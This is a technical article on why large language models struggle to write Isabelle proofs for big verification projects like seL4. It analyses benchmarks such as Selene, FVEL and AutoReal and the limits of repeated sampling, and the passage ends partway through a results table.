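# Why single-shot and retrieval-based LLM proof generation stalls on large formal verification projects

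## Proof assistants, the seL4 project and the claim to be tested

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input the specification allows. These proofs are far too long to check by eye, so engineers write them in a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, which is software that checks whether a proof of a theorem is correct. The best-known proof assistants are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Engineers have used them to verify the optimising C compiler CompCert, the file system FSCQ, and the operating-system kernels CertiKOS and seL4.

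The work takes years and needs people who know both theorem proving and the system being verified. Large language models can now do part of it by writing proofs that a proof assistant accepts. But the most obvious way to use them, pasting in a theorem and asking for the whole proof, works much less well on these big projects than on short mathematical exercises. Knowing how people write the proofs helps explain why.

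### What a proof assistant does

To prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, a user types the claim into the proof assistant. The assistant displays a proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each. At first, the only goal is the claim itself. The user then types a tactic, a command that turns one proof state into the next. The natural choice is induction, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones, one for the empty list and one for a list with an extra element at the front. A second tactic, simplification, proves the first but gets stuck on the second, because that goal depends on how reversal acts on two lists joined end to end. The user proves that fact separately, as a lemma, and then uses it in the main proof. Any definition or proved lemma that a step uses is a premise of that step.

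*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) represents the proof process as a chain of states, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, in which each arrow is one tactic and the last state has no goals left. The proof script usually contains only the tactics. The proof assistant displays the intermediate states while it runs the script but doesn't save them in the file. Isabelle also has a declarative style, in which the author writes out the intermediate claims too, but seL4's engineers rarely use it. *Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) collected 5,464 seL4 lemmas for a benchmark and found that 5,419 had proofs that only list tactics, which it calls procedural.

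Some goals can be proved without a human-written tactic by using a hammer, which selects premises likely to help and passes the goal to automatic provers. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, selects a fixed number of facts from the library, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and runs outside provers such as Z3, E and Vampire. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild the result as an ordinary Isabelle step.

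None of these tools has to be reliable. Isabelle belongs to the LCF family of provers, in which only a small piece of code called the proof kernel can create a theorem. Every step has to pass through the kernel, whether a person, a tactic or an outside prover proposed it. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) notes that a faulty prover therefore cannot introduce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any step it cannot reproduce. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) adds that Isabelle can export a proof for a separate, simple checker to verify again. A bad proof therefore wastes its author's time but does no other harm. These checks establish that the proof proves the statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. The seL4 project tells readers who are worried about the proof to worry instead about its assumptions,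 which are much more likely to cause problems.

This matters for software written by AI because the check is the same for any author, so nobody has to trust, or even understand, the model that produced the code and the proof. People can focus on the specification and the assumptions, which the check does not cover.

### seL4 and its layers

Much of the evidence about large projects comes from seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privileges, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible by running device drivers and other services outside it. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives seL4's size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are tokens that the kernel stores for them. Each capability carries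 authority over some object, such as a thread or a region of memory.

Klein and colleagues point out that shrinking a kernel this far leaves its parts highly interdependent, and their diagram of which function calls which is a dense tangle. They handled this complexity by describing the kernel at several levels of detail and proving that the descriptions agree.

The abstract specification is the top level of the functional proof. It describes the effect of each system call in logical terms and leaves out how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification, one level down, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote it as a prototype in Haskell and then translated it into Isabelle automatically. The C code is the next level, and Isabelle reads it using a formal definition of what C programs mean. A further proof, which uses other tools besides Isabelle, connects the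 C code to the binary that runs on the processor. The security proofs sit above the abstract specification and cover integrity, which means that an application cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn data without authorisation.

Refinement links the levels. Cock, Klein and Sewell, in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, define it by running both levels from the same starting point through the same sequence of events. The lower level refines the upper one if the upper one allows every outcome the lower one can reach. To prove this, they set up a relation between the states of the two levels and show that initialisation establishes it, that each step preserves it, and that related states look identical from outside. They then split the proof by function so that several people can work on it at once.

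Certain kinds of property, once proved about the short, abstract specification, also hold for the C code. Integrity is one of them. Klein and colleagues proved it on the abstract specification in 7.4 person-months and estimated that working directly on the source code would have taken ten times as long. Confidentiality does not carry over to the C code automatically. To make it do so, they had to remove nondeterminism from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs to match, which took 18.5 person-months.

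Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every kernel operation. Klein and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the properties in the design proof concern preserving them. Suppose the scheduler keeps its threads in a doubly linked list, and the invariant is that all the back links point to the right place. The proof has to cover the functions that handle the list and also show that no other code in the kernel accidentally damages it. This leads to a very large number of lemmas that are similar but differ in details that matter.

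Isabelle stores all this in theory files. Each theory imports others, and related theories form a session, which works much like a software package. Isabelle can build a session once and save the result, so later sessions can load it without rechecking it. In the L4.verified repository, where the seL4 proofs live, each major directory corresponds roughly to one session: the abstract specification, its invariants, the refinement to the executable level, the refinement to C, access control, information flow, and several libraries.

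Theories import freely across these session boundaries. Zhang et al. give the example of AInvs, the session of invariants on the abstract specification, which depends on four other sessions. One of its theories, Untyped_AI, draws on another theory in AInvs and one in the general library session, Lib. Anyone proving a lemma there can use hundreds or thousands of definitions and lemmas from five sessions, but needs only a handful. Proof steps can also be slow to test. He et al. found that a single step in CRefine, the session where the refinement to C takes place, can take more than a minute to run.

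### What it cost, and how many theorems there are

Klein and colleagues count 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel and 20.5 for proving it correct. About 11 person-years of the proof effort went into proofs specific to seL4, and 9 went into general tools and libraries. The refinement from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, and four fifths of that went into invariants. The refinement from the executable specification to C took 3. The security proofs added 4.1. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, gives a round total of 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification, and estimates that repeating the work would take fewer than 10.

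The proofs have kept growing. In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported 480,000 lines of Isabelle proofs and specifications; seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proofs. Much of the later work covers new features and processors. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, finished a correctness proof for a real-time version of seL4 on RISC-V processors. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. According to seL4's page on its proofs, the project knows of no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the first proof was completed in 2009.

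Published counts of seL4's theorems disagree by a factor of more than ten. The most widely used collection comes from Lin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *FVEL*, who replayed the proofs by machine and recorded each step. Other researchers counted other things:

| Count | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,464 | Zhang and colleagues | Lemmas from 11 sessions, without proofs longer than 20 lines and without lemmas inside "contexts" or "locales", Isabelle's devices for theorems with parameters |
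| About 20,000 | He and colleagues | Theorems and lemmas in the project, as a round figure |
| 29,125 | Lin and colleagues | Lemmas in 758 theories, without files that failed to replay, documentation, or the tools that translate C |
| 66,913 | Ahn and colleagues | Theorem-style declarations found by a simple scan of 2,016 theory files |
| More than 100,000 | Ahn and colleagues | "Lemmas and theorems", in a general description of the project |

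The three precise figures are compatible, since one comes from a filtered benchmark, one from a replay and one from a text scan. The gap between the replay and the text scan is probably due in part to hardware, because the repository holds separate versions of many theories for different processors, and a text scan counts them all while a build for one processor does not. The project also grew between 2024 and 2026. The two round figures are harder to explain. He and colleagues write "around 20K" but run their own experiments on the collection of 29,125, and the figure of 100,000 appears in the same paper as 66,913. These differences matter when comparing methods, because a success rate on one of these collections does not carry over to another.

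### A lemma to follow through

He and colleagues illustrate seL4 proofs with a lemma called cap_swap_valid_objs, which belongs to the invariants of the abstract specification. Capabilities sit in slots, and the operation cap_swap exchanges the contents of two of them. The invariant valid_objs requires every object in the kernel's memory to meet its validity conditions, which He and colleagues paraphrase as the absence of dangling pointers, references to things that no longer exist. The lemma states that a swap does not break this invariant. With the swap written as cap_swap c a c′ b, where capability c starts in slot a and c′ in slot b, it reads:

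{ valid_objs ∧ valid_cap c ∧ valid_cap c′ ∧ tcb_cap_valid c b ∧ tcb_cap_valid c′ a }
cap_swap c a c′ b
{ valid_objs }

This is a Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the program f runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Cock and colleagues define it so that Q must hold for every result and every new state that f could produce, because the abstract specification sometimes allows more than one. Besides the invariant, the precondition has four parts, two for each capability. Each capability must be valid, and it must be acceptable in the slot it is about to enter. The second requirement matters when the slot belongs to a thread control block, the kernel's record of a thread.

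The human proof has three steps.

1. `apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)`. The simplifier, simp, rewrites a goal with known equations. Here it replaces the name cap_swap with its definition, so that the goal now contains the body of the operation: put c′ in slot a, put c in slot b, then update the kernel's records of which capability derives from which.
2. `apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs | simp split del: if_split)+`. The wp tactic does the main work and simp tidies up where wp cannot proceed. The bar separates the alternatives, and the plus sign repeats the choice until nothing more changes. The words after simp switch off a rule that would split the goal in two at every "if".
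3. `done`. No goals remain, and Isabelle records the lemma as proved.

The name wp is short for weakest precondition. The tactic starts from the condition wanted at the end and works backwards through the program, computing what must be true before each instruction. Apart from record-keeping, the program here makes two writes. The second puts c in slot b, and valid_objs must hold after it. The lemma set_cap_valid_objs guarantees valid_objs after a single write if the invariant held before, the new capability is valid, and the capability suits its slot. So three conditions must hold between the two writes: valid_objs, valid_cap c and tcb_cap_valid c b. These become the target for the first write, which puts c′ in slot a. The same lemma establishes valid_objs there, but requires two more conditions, valid_cap c′ and tcb_cap_valid c′ a. Other lemmas have to show that the first write preserves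 the two conditions about c. The result is the five-part precondition in the statement.

Cock and colleagues show how the tactic works on a nearly identical case, two successive updates to the objects that seL4 uses for passing messages. The tactic first replaces the stated precondition with a blank and adds a goal to prove later, that the stated precondition implies whatever ends up in the blank. Each rule it applies fills in more of the blank. At the end only the added goal remains, and it is an ordinary logical formula with no program in it. When the target is a conjunction, as it is halfway through the swap, a further rule lets the tactic treat the parts separately.

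The script names only three facts, one of them just to stop simp from using it. The wp tactic finds the other facts the proof needs in a collection of lemmas that seL4's engineers have tagged for it over the years. The new lemma carries the tag too, so later proofs can use it without naming it. The text of the script therefore shows a reader or a language model little of the reasoning. When He and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on this lemma, both failed.

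### Measuring dependence

A lemma's direct dependencies are the definitions that its statement mentions and the premises that its proof uses, including those that a tactic like wp applies without the proof naming them. Its transitive dependencies are its direct dependencies, their direct dependencies, and so on. Its dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of definitions and lemmas beneath it. An invented project with ten items shows how much the three can differ. T is the theorem of interest, the Ls are lemmas and the Ds are definitions.

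| Item | Depends directly on |
|---|---|
| T | L1, L2, D1 |
| L1 | L3, D2 |
| L2 | L3 |
| L3 | L4, D1 |
| L4 | D3, D4 |
| L5 | D2, D3 |
| D1 | nothing |
| D2 | D3 |
| D3 | D4 |
| D4 | nothing |

T has three direct dependencies and eight transitive ones, which are all the other items except L5. Its depth is 5, along the chain L1, L3, L4, D3, D4. L2 has only one direct dependency, but it has five transitive ones and a depth of 4. T does not need L5, but L5 shares definitions with the lemmas that T does need, so a search for similar text might well return it.

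A proof can have a deep chain of dependencies without being hard, because whoever proves T can use L1 without reading its proof or anything below it. Depth matters when the author has to unfold definitions to find out what a statement means, or when a tactic runs into something several layers down. The number of direct dependencies better reflects the everyday problem of finding the right lemmas among thousands. Published depth figures for seL4 also need care because Lin and colleagues measure depth by the imports between theory files, and a file may import a great deal that a given lemma never uses.

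### Ways of using a model, and the claim about them

Researchers have tried language models on such projects in several ways. In single-shot generation, the model receives the theorem statement and a fixed prompt, perhaps with a few example proofs, and writes a complete proof without seeing any intermediate proof state. Repeated sampling draws many independent attempts from the same prompt and keeps any that the proof assistant accepts. Surface-similarity retrieval finds lemmas or example proofs whose text resembles the goal and adds them to the prompt. In step-by-step search, the model proposes one tactic at a time, the proof assistant runs it, and the search continues from the most promising of the resulting states. An agent is a model working in a loop with tools that let it read files, run the checker and revise its own work.

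Ahn and colleagues argue that the first three of these do not scale. They say most existing methods treat proof writing as either a "single-shot generation task or a shallow retrieval-augmented process" and rely on repeated sampling to accumulate successes. They accept that this works to some extent when a proof needs little context, but argue that it breaks down on operating systems, microkernels and verified compilers, where proofs depend on one another "across files, modules, and abstraction layers". They also suspect that better models alone may not solve the problem. Their system, PROMISE, searches step by step and looks for past proofs whose intermediate states resemble the current one.

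The claim bundles together at least four assertions, and each could be true or false without the others.

- **The model has no access to the proof state.** In single-shot generation it has to predict what each tactic will leave behind. He and colleagues think this is especially costly in seL4, because the meaning of a procedural proof lies in the states and hardly at all in the script.
- **More attempts add little.** If the model lacks some piece of information, it lacks it on the thirtieth try as well, since the prompt has not changed.
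- **Textual similarity picks the wrong help.** Two lemmas can share most of their words and need quite different proofs, while a lemma about some other part of the kernel may have just the right shape.
- **The right premises are not enough.** A model with the correct lemmas in front of it still has to choose the tactics and their order. He and colleagues report that models struggle even when the relevant libraries are fully provided.

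The first assertion is true of single-shot generation by definition, though how much it limits performance remains open. The other three are empirical and may hold for one model but fail for a stronger one. This is a concern because Ahn and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, all well behind the best systems of 2026. The last two assertions also point to different remedies. If textual similarity is the main obstacle, a better way of choosing lemmas should fix most of the trouble, and single-shot generation could still work. If models fail even with the right lemmas in the prompt, single-shot generation would have to be replaced with another way of writing the proof.

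## Writing a whole proof in one pass

A model that writes a whole proof in one pass has to predict the goals that a person would see on the screen after each tactic. Isabelle checks the script only afterwards, and one wrong prediction usually makes the script fail.

### What the script leaves out

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Selene benchmark from seL4's lemmas, print a short procedural proof that shows how much the text omits. Its lemma states that an operation called unbind_notification preserves an invariant of the scheduler. The first tactic unfolds the operation's definition, and the second splits the resulting program after its first instruction. The third is `apply (case_tac ntfnptra, simp, wp, simp)`, which begins by treating the possible values of ntfnptra as separate cases. That name does not appear in the lemma, which uses ntfnptr, without the final "a". Isabelle adds the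 letter when a step introduces a variable whose name is already taken. A person can copy the new name from the screen, but a model writing the proof without seeing the intermediate proof states has to predict that the second tactic will introduce a variable, that its name will clash, and what Isabelle will rename it.

The rest of that line also depends on the proof state. The case distinction produces two goals, and the three tactics after it finish the first, so the next line of the script starts on the second. If the first goal had needed one more simplification, every later line would have acted on the wrong goal.

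It is also hard to tell from the script what its tactics do. The simplifier automatically uses hundreds of equations registered in earlier theories, much as wp uses its tagged lemmas. The same `apply wp` can therefore finish a goal in one theory file but leave it unfinished in another with different imports, and its effect can change when somebody tags a new lemma. A model can't predict how far the tactic will get at a particular point in seL4 just from knowing the syntax of wp, or even the theory of weakest preconditions.

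A single-pass model may thus lack two separate things, the proof state and knowledge of the project's definitions, its lemma names and what its tactics will do with them. Most of that project knowledge is in the project's files, and a model could in principle learn it in training or read it in the prompt. The two problems are easy to confuse because a failed proof often looks the same either way.

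### GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on the running example

When He and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove cap_swap_valid_objs, the prompt contained the lemma's statement but no definition of cap_swap and no list of available lemmas. The researchers turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the published proof. Each model reasoned for about a minute and correctly recognised the lemma as part of seL4.

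One model wrote four lines: `apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)`, `apply wp`, `apply clarsimp` and `done`. The first line matches the human proof exactly. The second uses the right tactic but omits set_cap_valid_objs, the lemma that the human proof gives it. The human proof also alternates wp with simp, whereas this script runs wp once and then clarsimp. The clarsimp tactic combines simplification with some routine logical steps and works only on the first goal. At `done`, Isabelle reported seven remaining subgoals. The first contains variables such as y, ya and slot1_p, which do not occur in the lemma being proved. They come from the body of cap_swap, which the script unfolds but the model was never shown.

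The other model named set_cap_valid_objs correctly, along with four more facts for wp to use. But Isabelle rejected the script's first line, `apply (rule hoare_seq_ext)`, because no fact of that name was available. Even with a valid name, the step would probably have failed. Such a rule applies to a program made of one instruction followed by others, and the script as He and colleagues print it hasn't yet unfolded cap_swap, so the program is still a single name. The human proof relies only on the definition and the lemma, and each script contains one of the two.

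He and colleagues call hoare_seq_ext a hallucination, a lemma that doesn't exist in the library. But it once did, since the proof of unbind_notification_valid_sched that Zhang and colleagues print uses it twice. The maintainers sometimes clean up such names. Logical Hacking's *Commit Graph*, a change log from a copy of the seL4 proofs, shows that they removed the prefix "hoare_" from one family of lemmas in January 2023 and deleted several duplicates. Those entries concern other lemmas, but the most likely explanation is that the model reproduced an old name. That is a less serious error than inventing one, and a search of the current files would have exposed it.

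He and colleagues then sent Isabelle's error messages back to the models for several rounds, and the revised proofs failed too. The hidden proof state is probably not the only cause, because the message about seven subgoals contains part of that state, so at least one model presumably saw some of what it had been missing. In the models' reasoning, He and colleagues found repeated misunderstandings of what wp and set_cap_valid_objs do, which is a gap in project knowledge.

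This example shows only that two strong models of late 2025 could fail on a three-step proof in a project they recognised. He and colleagues chose the lemma to illustrate a difficulty, so it doesn't indicate how often such failures occur. Because the prompt omitted the definitions, the lemmas and the proof state, the example also can't show which omission caused the failures. Larger experiments come closer to separating the effects of these omissions.

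### Selene: GPT-4 with five examples

The first obstacle for Selene (Zhang et al., 2024) was the time it took to check a proof. Isabelle builds whole sessions, so testing one new proof could mean rechecking thousands of unrelated lemmas. Selene's solution, lemma isolation, splits the session in two. For the lemma strengthen_Not, from the theory Untyped_AI in the session AInvs, the first new session holds everything that comes before the lemma, including the theories Untyped_AI imports and a copy of Untyped_AI cut off just above the lemma. Isabelle builds this session once and saves it. The second session contains only strengthen_Not, and Isabelle reruns only this session for each new attempt. Average checking time fell from 146–217 seconds, depending on the kind of lemma, to 36–51 seconds.

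Isabelle has the isolated lemma's whole context, but the model sees none of it. In the basic experiment, GPT-4 received an instruction, five example lemmas with their proofs, and the statement of the lemma to prove. The instruction described the model as an experienced programmer who knew Isabelle and seL4 well, and asked for a proof without commentary. The examples were fixed and came from the same difficulty level as the target. An attempt failed if it ran beyond 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), took Isabelle more than ten minutes, or used a command that lets an author skip a proof.

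The levels reflect the length of the human proof, which is one line for P1 lemmas, two to six for P2, and seven to twenty for P3. A fourth group, D, contains lemmas with declarative proofs, which include explicit intermediate claims. Most of these are about as long as the P3 proofs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Zhang and colleagues report for each level.

| Level | Lemmas tested | Proved by GPT-4 in one attempt | Proved in up to five attempts |
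|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 139 | 58 (41.7%) | 72 (51.8%) |
| P2 | 104 | 8 (7.7%) | 13 (12.5%) |
| P3 | 59 | 0 | 1 (1.7%) |
| D | 38 | 4 (10.5%) | 6 (15.8%) |
| All | 340 | 70 (20.6%) | 92 (27.1%) |

Lemmas with one-line proofs make up 41% of those tested and 78% of those GPT-4 proved in five attempts. GPT-4 proved 20 of the other 201 lemmas. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model in the study, proved 35.3% of the one-line lemmas and 5.8% of the P2 lemmas, also in five attempts.

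Hidden proof states seem to explain the steep fall from P1 to P3, since each extra line adds another state to predict. The comparison between P3 and D supports this explanation. GPT-4 proved six of the 38 declarative lemmas but only one of the 59 procedural lemmas of similar length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate goals makes the reasoning easier, and it also puts part of the proof state into the text. However, the numbers are small, and the two groups may differ in other ways. GPT-4 had probably also seen far more declarative proofs in training, because most published Isabelle mathematics uses that style.

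In the P1 column, GPT-4 failed on 67 of the 139 one-line lemmas after five attempts. Better access to proof states would have done little for these, though, because a one-line proof has hardly any hidden intermediate state. The goal is the lemma itself, which the model can read in the prompt.

GPT-4 failed on the lemma irq_state_back, for example, because its proof cited a fact that doesn't exist. The human proof is `by simp`, and GPT-3.5-turbo produced the same proof. GPT-4 also gave the simplifier a fact called internal_state_if_def. The name was a reasonable guess, since Isabelle normally names the equation behind a definition by adding "_def", but Isabelle rejected the whole proof because there was no such fact. GPT-4's recall was better on other lemmas. It proved cte_wp_at_conj with cte_wp_at_caps_of_state, a real seL4 lemma that appears in neither the statement nor the human proof,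 so it must have retained at least some of the library from training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute 40% of GPT-4's first-attempt failures across all four levels to names that Isabelle didn't recognise, and 54% to faulty logic, such as unsuitable tactics or unfinished goals. The first category plainly reflects missing knowledge of the project. The second is ambiguous, because a proof can end with unfinished goals if the model misjudged the proof state or if it didn't know the lemma that would have finished them.

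### FVEL: training on finished scripts

An obvious remedy for missing project knowledge is to train a model on the project. In FVEL (2024), Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the 29,125 lemmas they had extracted from seL4. Each training example had a lemma's statement as input and its complete human proof as output. Their dataset also contains the proof state at every step, but this training didn't use it.

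Each model wrote one proof per lemma, with no examples in the prompt and with decoding set to choose the most probable output. Lin and colleagues manually added the necessary imports and theorems to the Isabelle environment. As in Selene, this let the checker accept correct references but did not help the model.

| Model | Test set (1,077 lemmas), before and after training | Harder test set (852 lemmas), before and after |
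|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26 → 74 | 19 → 49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39 → 88 | 27 → 64 |

Training more than doubled every figure, but the best result on the main test set was only 8.2%. The printed examples suggest that much of the gain came from learning the style of seL4's proofs. For a lemma about subtraction on machine words, the untrained Mistral began by assuming the statement it was supposed to prove, then worked aimlessly through some algebra towards a contradiction. After training, it wrote `by (simp add: not_eq_complement)`, a short, correct proof that uses a real lemma from the library.

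Lin and colleagues blame the low scores on the small amount of verification data and on the tactic style, whose scripts make no sense without the proof states. The second explanation can account for only part of the result. About 42% of the lemmas in their full collection have one-step proofs, and the test set is a random sample, so it should contain about 450 of them. Even if all 88 of Llama's successes were one-step proofs, it missed about four fifths of the one-step lemmas. No state was hidden from the model in those cases, as with Selene's P1 lemmas. It seems that 26,000 finished scripts didn't teach these small models enough about which facts to use, at least when each model had only one attempt.

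### AutoReal: a single pass with explanations and context

The best evidence against blaming the single pass comes from AutoReal, described in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), small enough to run on local hardware. It writes complete scripts without consulting Isabelle along the way, and it proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 51.67%. The team compares this with GPT-4's 27.06% on Selene, but acknowledges that the different choice of theorems makes a direct comparison difficult.

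GPT-4 also had fewer attempts. It proved 27.06% with five attempts per lemma, while AutoReal had up to 256 per theorem, and a theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of them. With five attempts, AutoReal proved 37.12%. That lead over GPT-4 is much smaller, but AutoReal is a far smaller model and used the same one-pass method.

The team changed the training data and the prompt. For the training data, they started from the step-by-step records that Lin and colleagues had extracted, and used the proof states that FVEL's training had ignored. For each step, they gave a language model the lemma, the tactic, and the goals before and after it, and asked for a one-paragraph explanation of what the tactic did and why. For example, one step in a lemma about powers of two splits the proof into the case where two numbers are equal and the case where they aren't. According to the explanation,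 the first case simplifies directly and the second leaves a new goal to prove. This produced about 200,000 explained steps. The team left out every step from theorems in the test.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, to write proofs in which a comment after each tactic explains it. An ordinary training script contains only the tactics a₁, a₂ and so on, while AutoReal's contains a₁, z₁, a₂, z₂ and so on, where each z explains the tactic before it and how that tactic changes the goals. Everything a language model has already written influences what it writes next, so a comment that describes the goals after one tactic can help it choose the next. The comments partly replace the display of current goals that a person would see on screen.

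AutoReal's method thus keeps the single pass but reduces one of its main disadvantages. The model still never sees a real proof state during the test. It describes the state itself in comments, which Isabelle ignores, so nothing corrects the description if it goes wrong. This appears to happen in a failed attempt that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show for a lemma from the confidentiality proofs. The first tactic unfolds many definitions at once and leaves a more complicated goal than the later steps seem designed for. The next tactic rewrites something with no clear connection to what remains, and the script ends with `done` while goals are still open. In a successful attempt at the same lemma, the model unfolded the definitions more cautiously and kept the simplifier from splitting the goal at every "if", as the human author did for cap_swap.

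The second change added project context to the prompt. In one of the team's examples, the model had to prove a lemma about lookup_extra_caps, which looks up a list of capabilities. The prompt contained the definition of this operation and the lemma mapME_set, which extends a fact about each lookup to the whole list of results. The model unfolded the definition and passed mapME_set to the wp method, and Isabelle accepted the proof.

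In the test, this context consisted of the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of the same theorem used. The team chose this context because it wanted to measure whether the model could write the proof once it had the right material. But the task is then much easier than the one a person faces on a new theorem, because somebody has already picked out the few facts that matter. For many short proofs, a list of those facts is most of the answer. The team says that in practice the human verifier would supply the context, because AutoReal can't yet find it automatically.

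### What AutoReal's ablations show

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. They tested four versions, each with the same number of attempts, on the 105 theorems in Syscall_AI. This theory is from the proofs of invariants on the abstract specification, the same part of seL4 as cap_swap_valid_objs.

| | No project context in the prompt | Project context in the prompt |
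|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as released | 1 (0.95%) | 6 (5.71%) |
| After training on explained steps | 24 (22.86%) | 57 (54.29%) |

Putting the right facts in the prompt helped the untrained model little, raising the number of theorems it proved from one to six. Training alone raised it to 24. The two together raised it to 57, about twice the total expected from adding the separate gains. The reason may be that training teaches how people use wp and simp in seL4 and which combinations tend to work, while the prompt gives the particular facts a theorem needs.

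The ablation doesn't show whether the explanations account for most of the improvement from training or very little of it. Training on explained steps teaches the model to describe proof states, but it also exposes the model to a huge number of seL4 scripts, and the experiment has no version trained on the same scripts without the explanations. FVEL is the closest comparison, but it used different base models, different theorems and one attempt instead of 256.

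AutoReal also did well outside seL4. The team tried it on three security-related projects from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments, covering a modern encryption scheme, RSA signatures and elliptic curves. It proved 243 of 451 theorems, or 53.88%, again with the facts from the human proofs in the prompt and up to 256 attempts. So the model could write working proofs with facts from projects that its fine-tuning data didn't cover.

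AutoReal's successful proofs are very short, however. The 341 seL4 proofs contain 670 steps, an average of just under two, counting the closing `done` where there is one. The human proofs in the dataset of Lin and colleagues average almost seven. A two-step proof has only one intermediate state for the model to predict, and if the second step is `done`, that state has no goals left. AutoReal therefore succeeded mostly where writing the proof in one pass is the smallest disadvantage, although the steps can still be dense, because one line can call several tactics and name several lemmas.

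The team also checked the comments in these proofs by hand. Only ten were inaccurate, apart from those attached to `done`, which were often nonsense. That is encouraging, but the check covered only successful proofs. A model that loses track of the goals usually produces a failed proof, so its worst descriptions of the state would be in the scripts the team didn't check.

### How much to blame on the single pass

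Single-shot generation fails on short proofs mostly because the model lacks project knowledge. GPT-4 and the FVEL models failed on large numbers of one-step proofs, even though the prompt showed them the only goal they needed. Adding the right facts to AutoReal's prompt raised the number of theorems it proved from 24 to 57. It wrote its proofs in one pass both times, so single-shot generation could prove the 33 extra theorems once it had those facts.

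AutoReal failed to prove the remaining 48 of the 105 theorems even with the human author's facts and 256 attempts. Hidden proof states could explain at most these 48 failures, and probably fewer, since some of the theorems may be too hard for a model of this size. GPT-4's record on Selene's longer lemmas, one success in 59, suggests that writing a proof in one pass becomes a greater handicap as proofs grow. But longer proofs also tend to need more lemmas, so missing knowledge becomes a bigger problem too. Separating the two effects would require running the same model twice on the same theorems with the same facts, and providing the real proof states in only one run. Neither Selene, FVEL nor AutoReal includes that comparison.

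## What more attempts add

When a model's proof fails, the simplest response is to ask for another. Ahn and colleagues argue that such repeated sampling adds little on large projects because the prompt never changes. Whether they are right depends on how the model's chance of success varies from theorem to theorem.

### Success in k attempts

Researchers measure repeated sampling with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose every attempt at a theorem has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

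pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.07, five attempts succeed about 30% of the time and thirty attempts about 89%.

Nobody knows p in advance, and a single run of k attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) use a steadier estimate in *Large Language Monkeys*. They draw at least k attempts, N in total, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one correct proof. That share is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one proof out of 32 is correct, a random group of five includes it with probability 5/32, or about 16%.

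### Why the curve flattens

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many theorems, and p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, differs between theorems. Two invented benchmarks of 100 theorems each show how much this variation matters. On each benchmark, a model proves ten theorems on average with one attempt per theorem.

| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 theorems have p = 0.1 | 10 | 41 | 96 |
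| 20 theorems have p = 0.5, the other 80 have p = 0 | 10 | 19 | 20 |

The attempts are independent in both rows. In the second row, the model proves the theorems it can in the first few attempts, and the remaining attempts go to theorems it can't prove.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the equal-chance curve is an upper bound. The failure probability (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal chances is higher than its value at the average chance. They also show that the score cannot exceed the share of problems with p above zero.

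Real benchmarks usually fall between these two rows, with many problems whose p is tiny but not zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially with k, but the unsolved share of the whole benchmark shrinks only as a power of k if enough problems have a p close to zero. If that share falls in proportion to k^−0.3, for example, halving it takes ten times as many attempts.

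Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. A model that hasn't seen a lemma's name might still guess it, but the chance can be too small to matter. In one of Brown and colleagues' programming tests, the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

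### Five against thirty attempts on seL4

Ahn and colleagues ran Selene's method on 223 seL4 theorems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, first with five attempts per theorem and then with thirty. The levels are Selene's. The last column shows the thirty-attempt result we would expect from the five-attempt result if every theorem at that level had the same p.

| Level | Theorems | Proved with 5 attempts | Proved with 30 attempts | Predicted for 30 with equal p |
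|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (one line) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 40 (40%) | 88% |
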